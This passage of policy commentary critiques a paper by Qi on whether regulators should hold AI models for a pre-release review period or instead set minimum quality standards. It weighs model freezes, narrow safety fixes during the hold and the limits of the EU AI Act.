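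Even with a correct proof, the result would depend on assumptions that fit some AI models poorly. In Qi's model, nobody looks for flaws during the delay. Qi acknowledges that the benefits of screening could outweigh the loss of quality, and that a delay improves quality if the developer can keep working on the model in the meantime. The assumption that better models do less harm is reasonable if "better" means more reliable, but an AI model that is better at hacking may be more dangerous.

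The concern about freezing a model is still reasonable. A developer that cannot change its model for ninety days will release a model that is three months old. It may also submit the model before finishing its own safety work if submitting early gets it to market first. A rule that allows narrow safety fixes during the hold, with a short extension for new tests, avoids much of this.

Qi would prefer a minimum quality standard to a delay, since a developer could not meet the standard by submitting early. The paper cites the EU AI Act as an example, although the Act does not require a frontier model to pass a test before release. The paper also concedes that European officials have struggled to write precise technical standards, and that a vague standard may turn into a delay in practice. A government can't set the passing score that Qi's rule would need for dangers that nobody can yet measure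 reliably, such as loss of control.
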